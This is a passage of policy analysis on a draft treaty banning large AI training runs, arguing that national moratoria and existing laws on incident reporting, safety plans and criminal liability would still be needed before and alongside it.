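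The draft ban on large training runs would do more to replace national commitments. No government with leading AI companies has prohibited such runs by itself, and none seems likely to while its rivals continue, so without the treaty there would probably be no ban. If the treaty entered into force with its inspections intact, a national moratorium would become redundant, much as Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did after the Biological Weapons Convention.

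National law on finished models would remain necessary. If the draft ban took effect now, companies could apparently still run the models behind the attack on Hugging Face. The draft also contains no general duty to report such an attack or compensate its victims. Dealing with such attacks would still require the EU's incident reports, California's published safety plans and ordinary criminal law.

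States would also need their own limits on training before the ban took effect. The draft has no clause on entry into force, so by default it would take effect only after every negotiating state had consented. Governments would then have another 120 days to gather their chips. Since the ban would not apply to completed training, developers would have a strong reason to finish their largest runs in the meantime. A national moratorium could prevent this, and governments could safely let it lapse once inspectors had confirmed that the large clusters were in declared sites.
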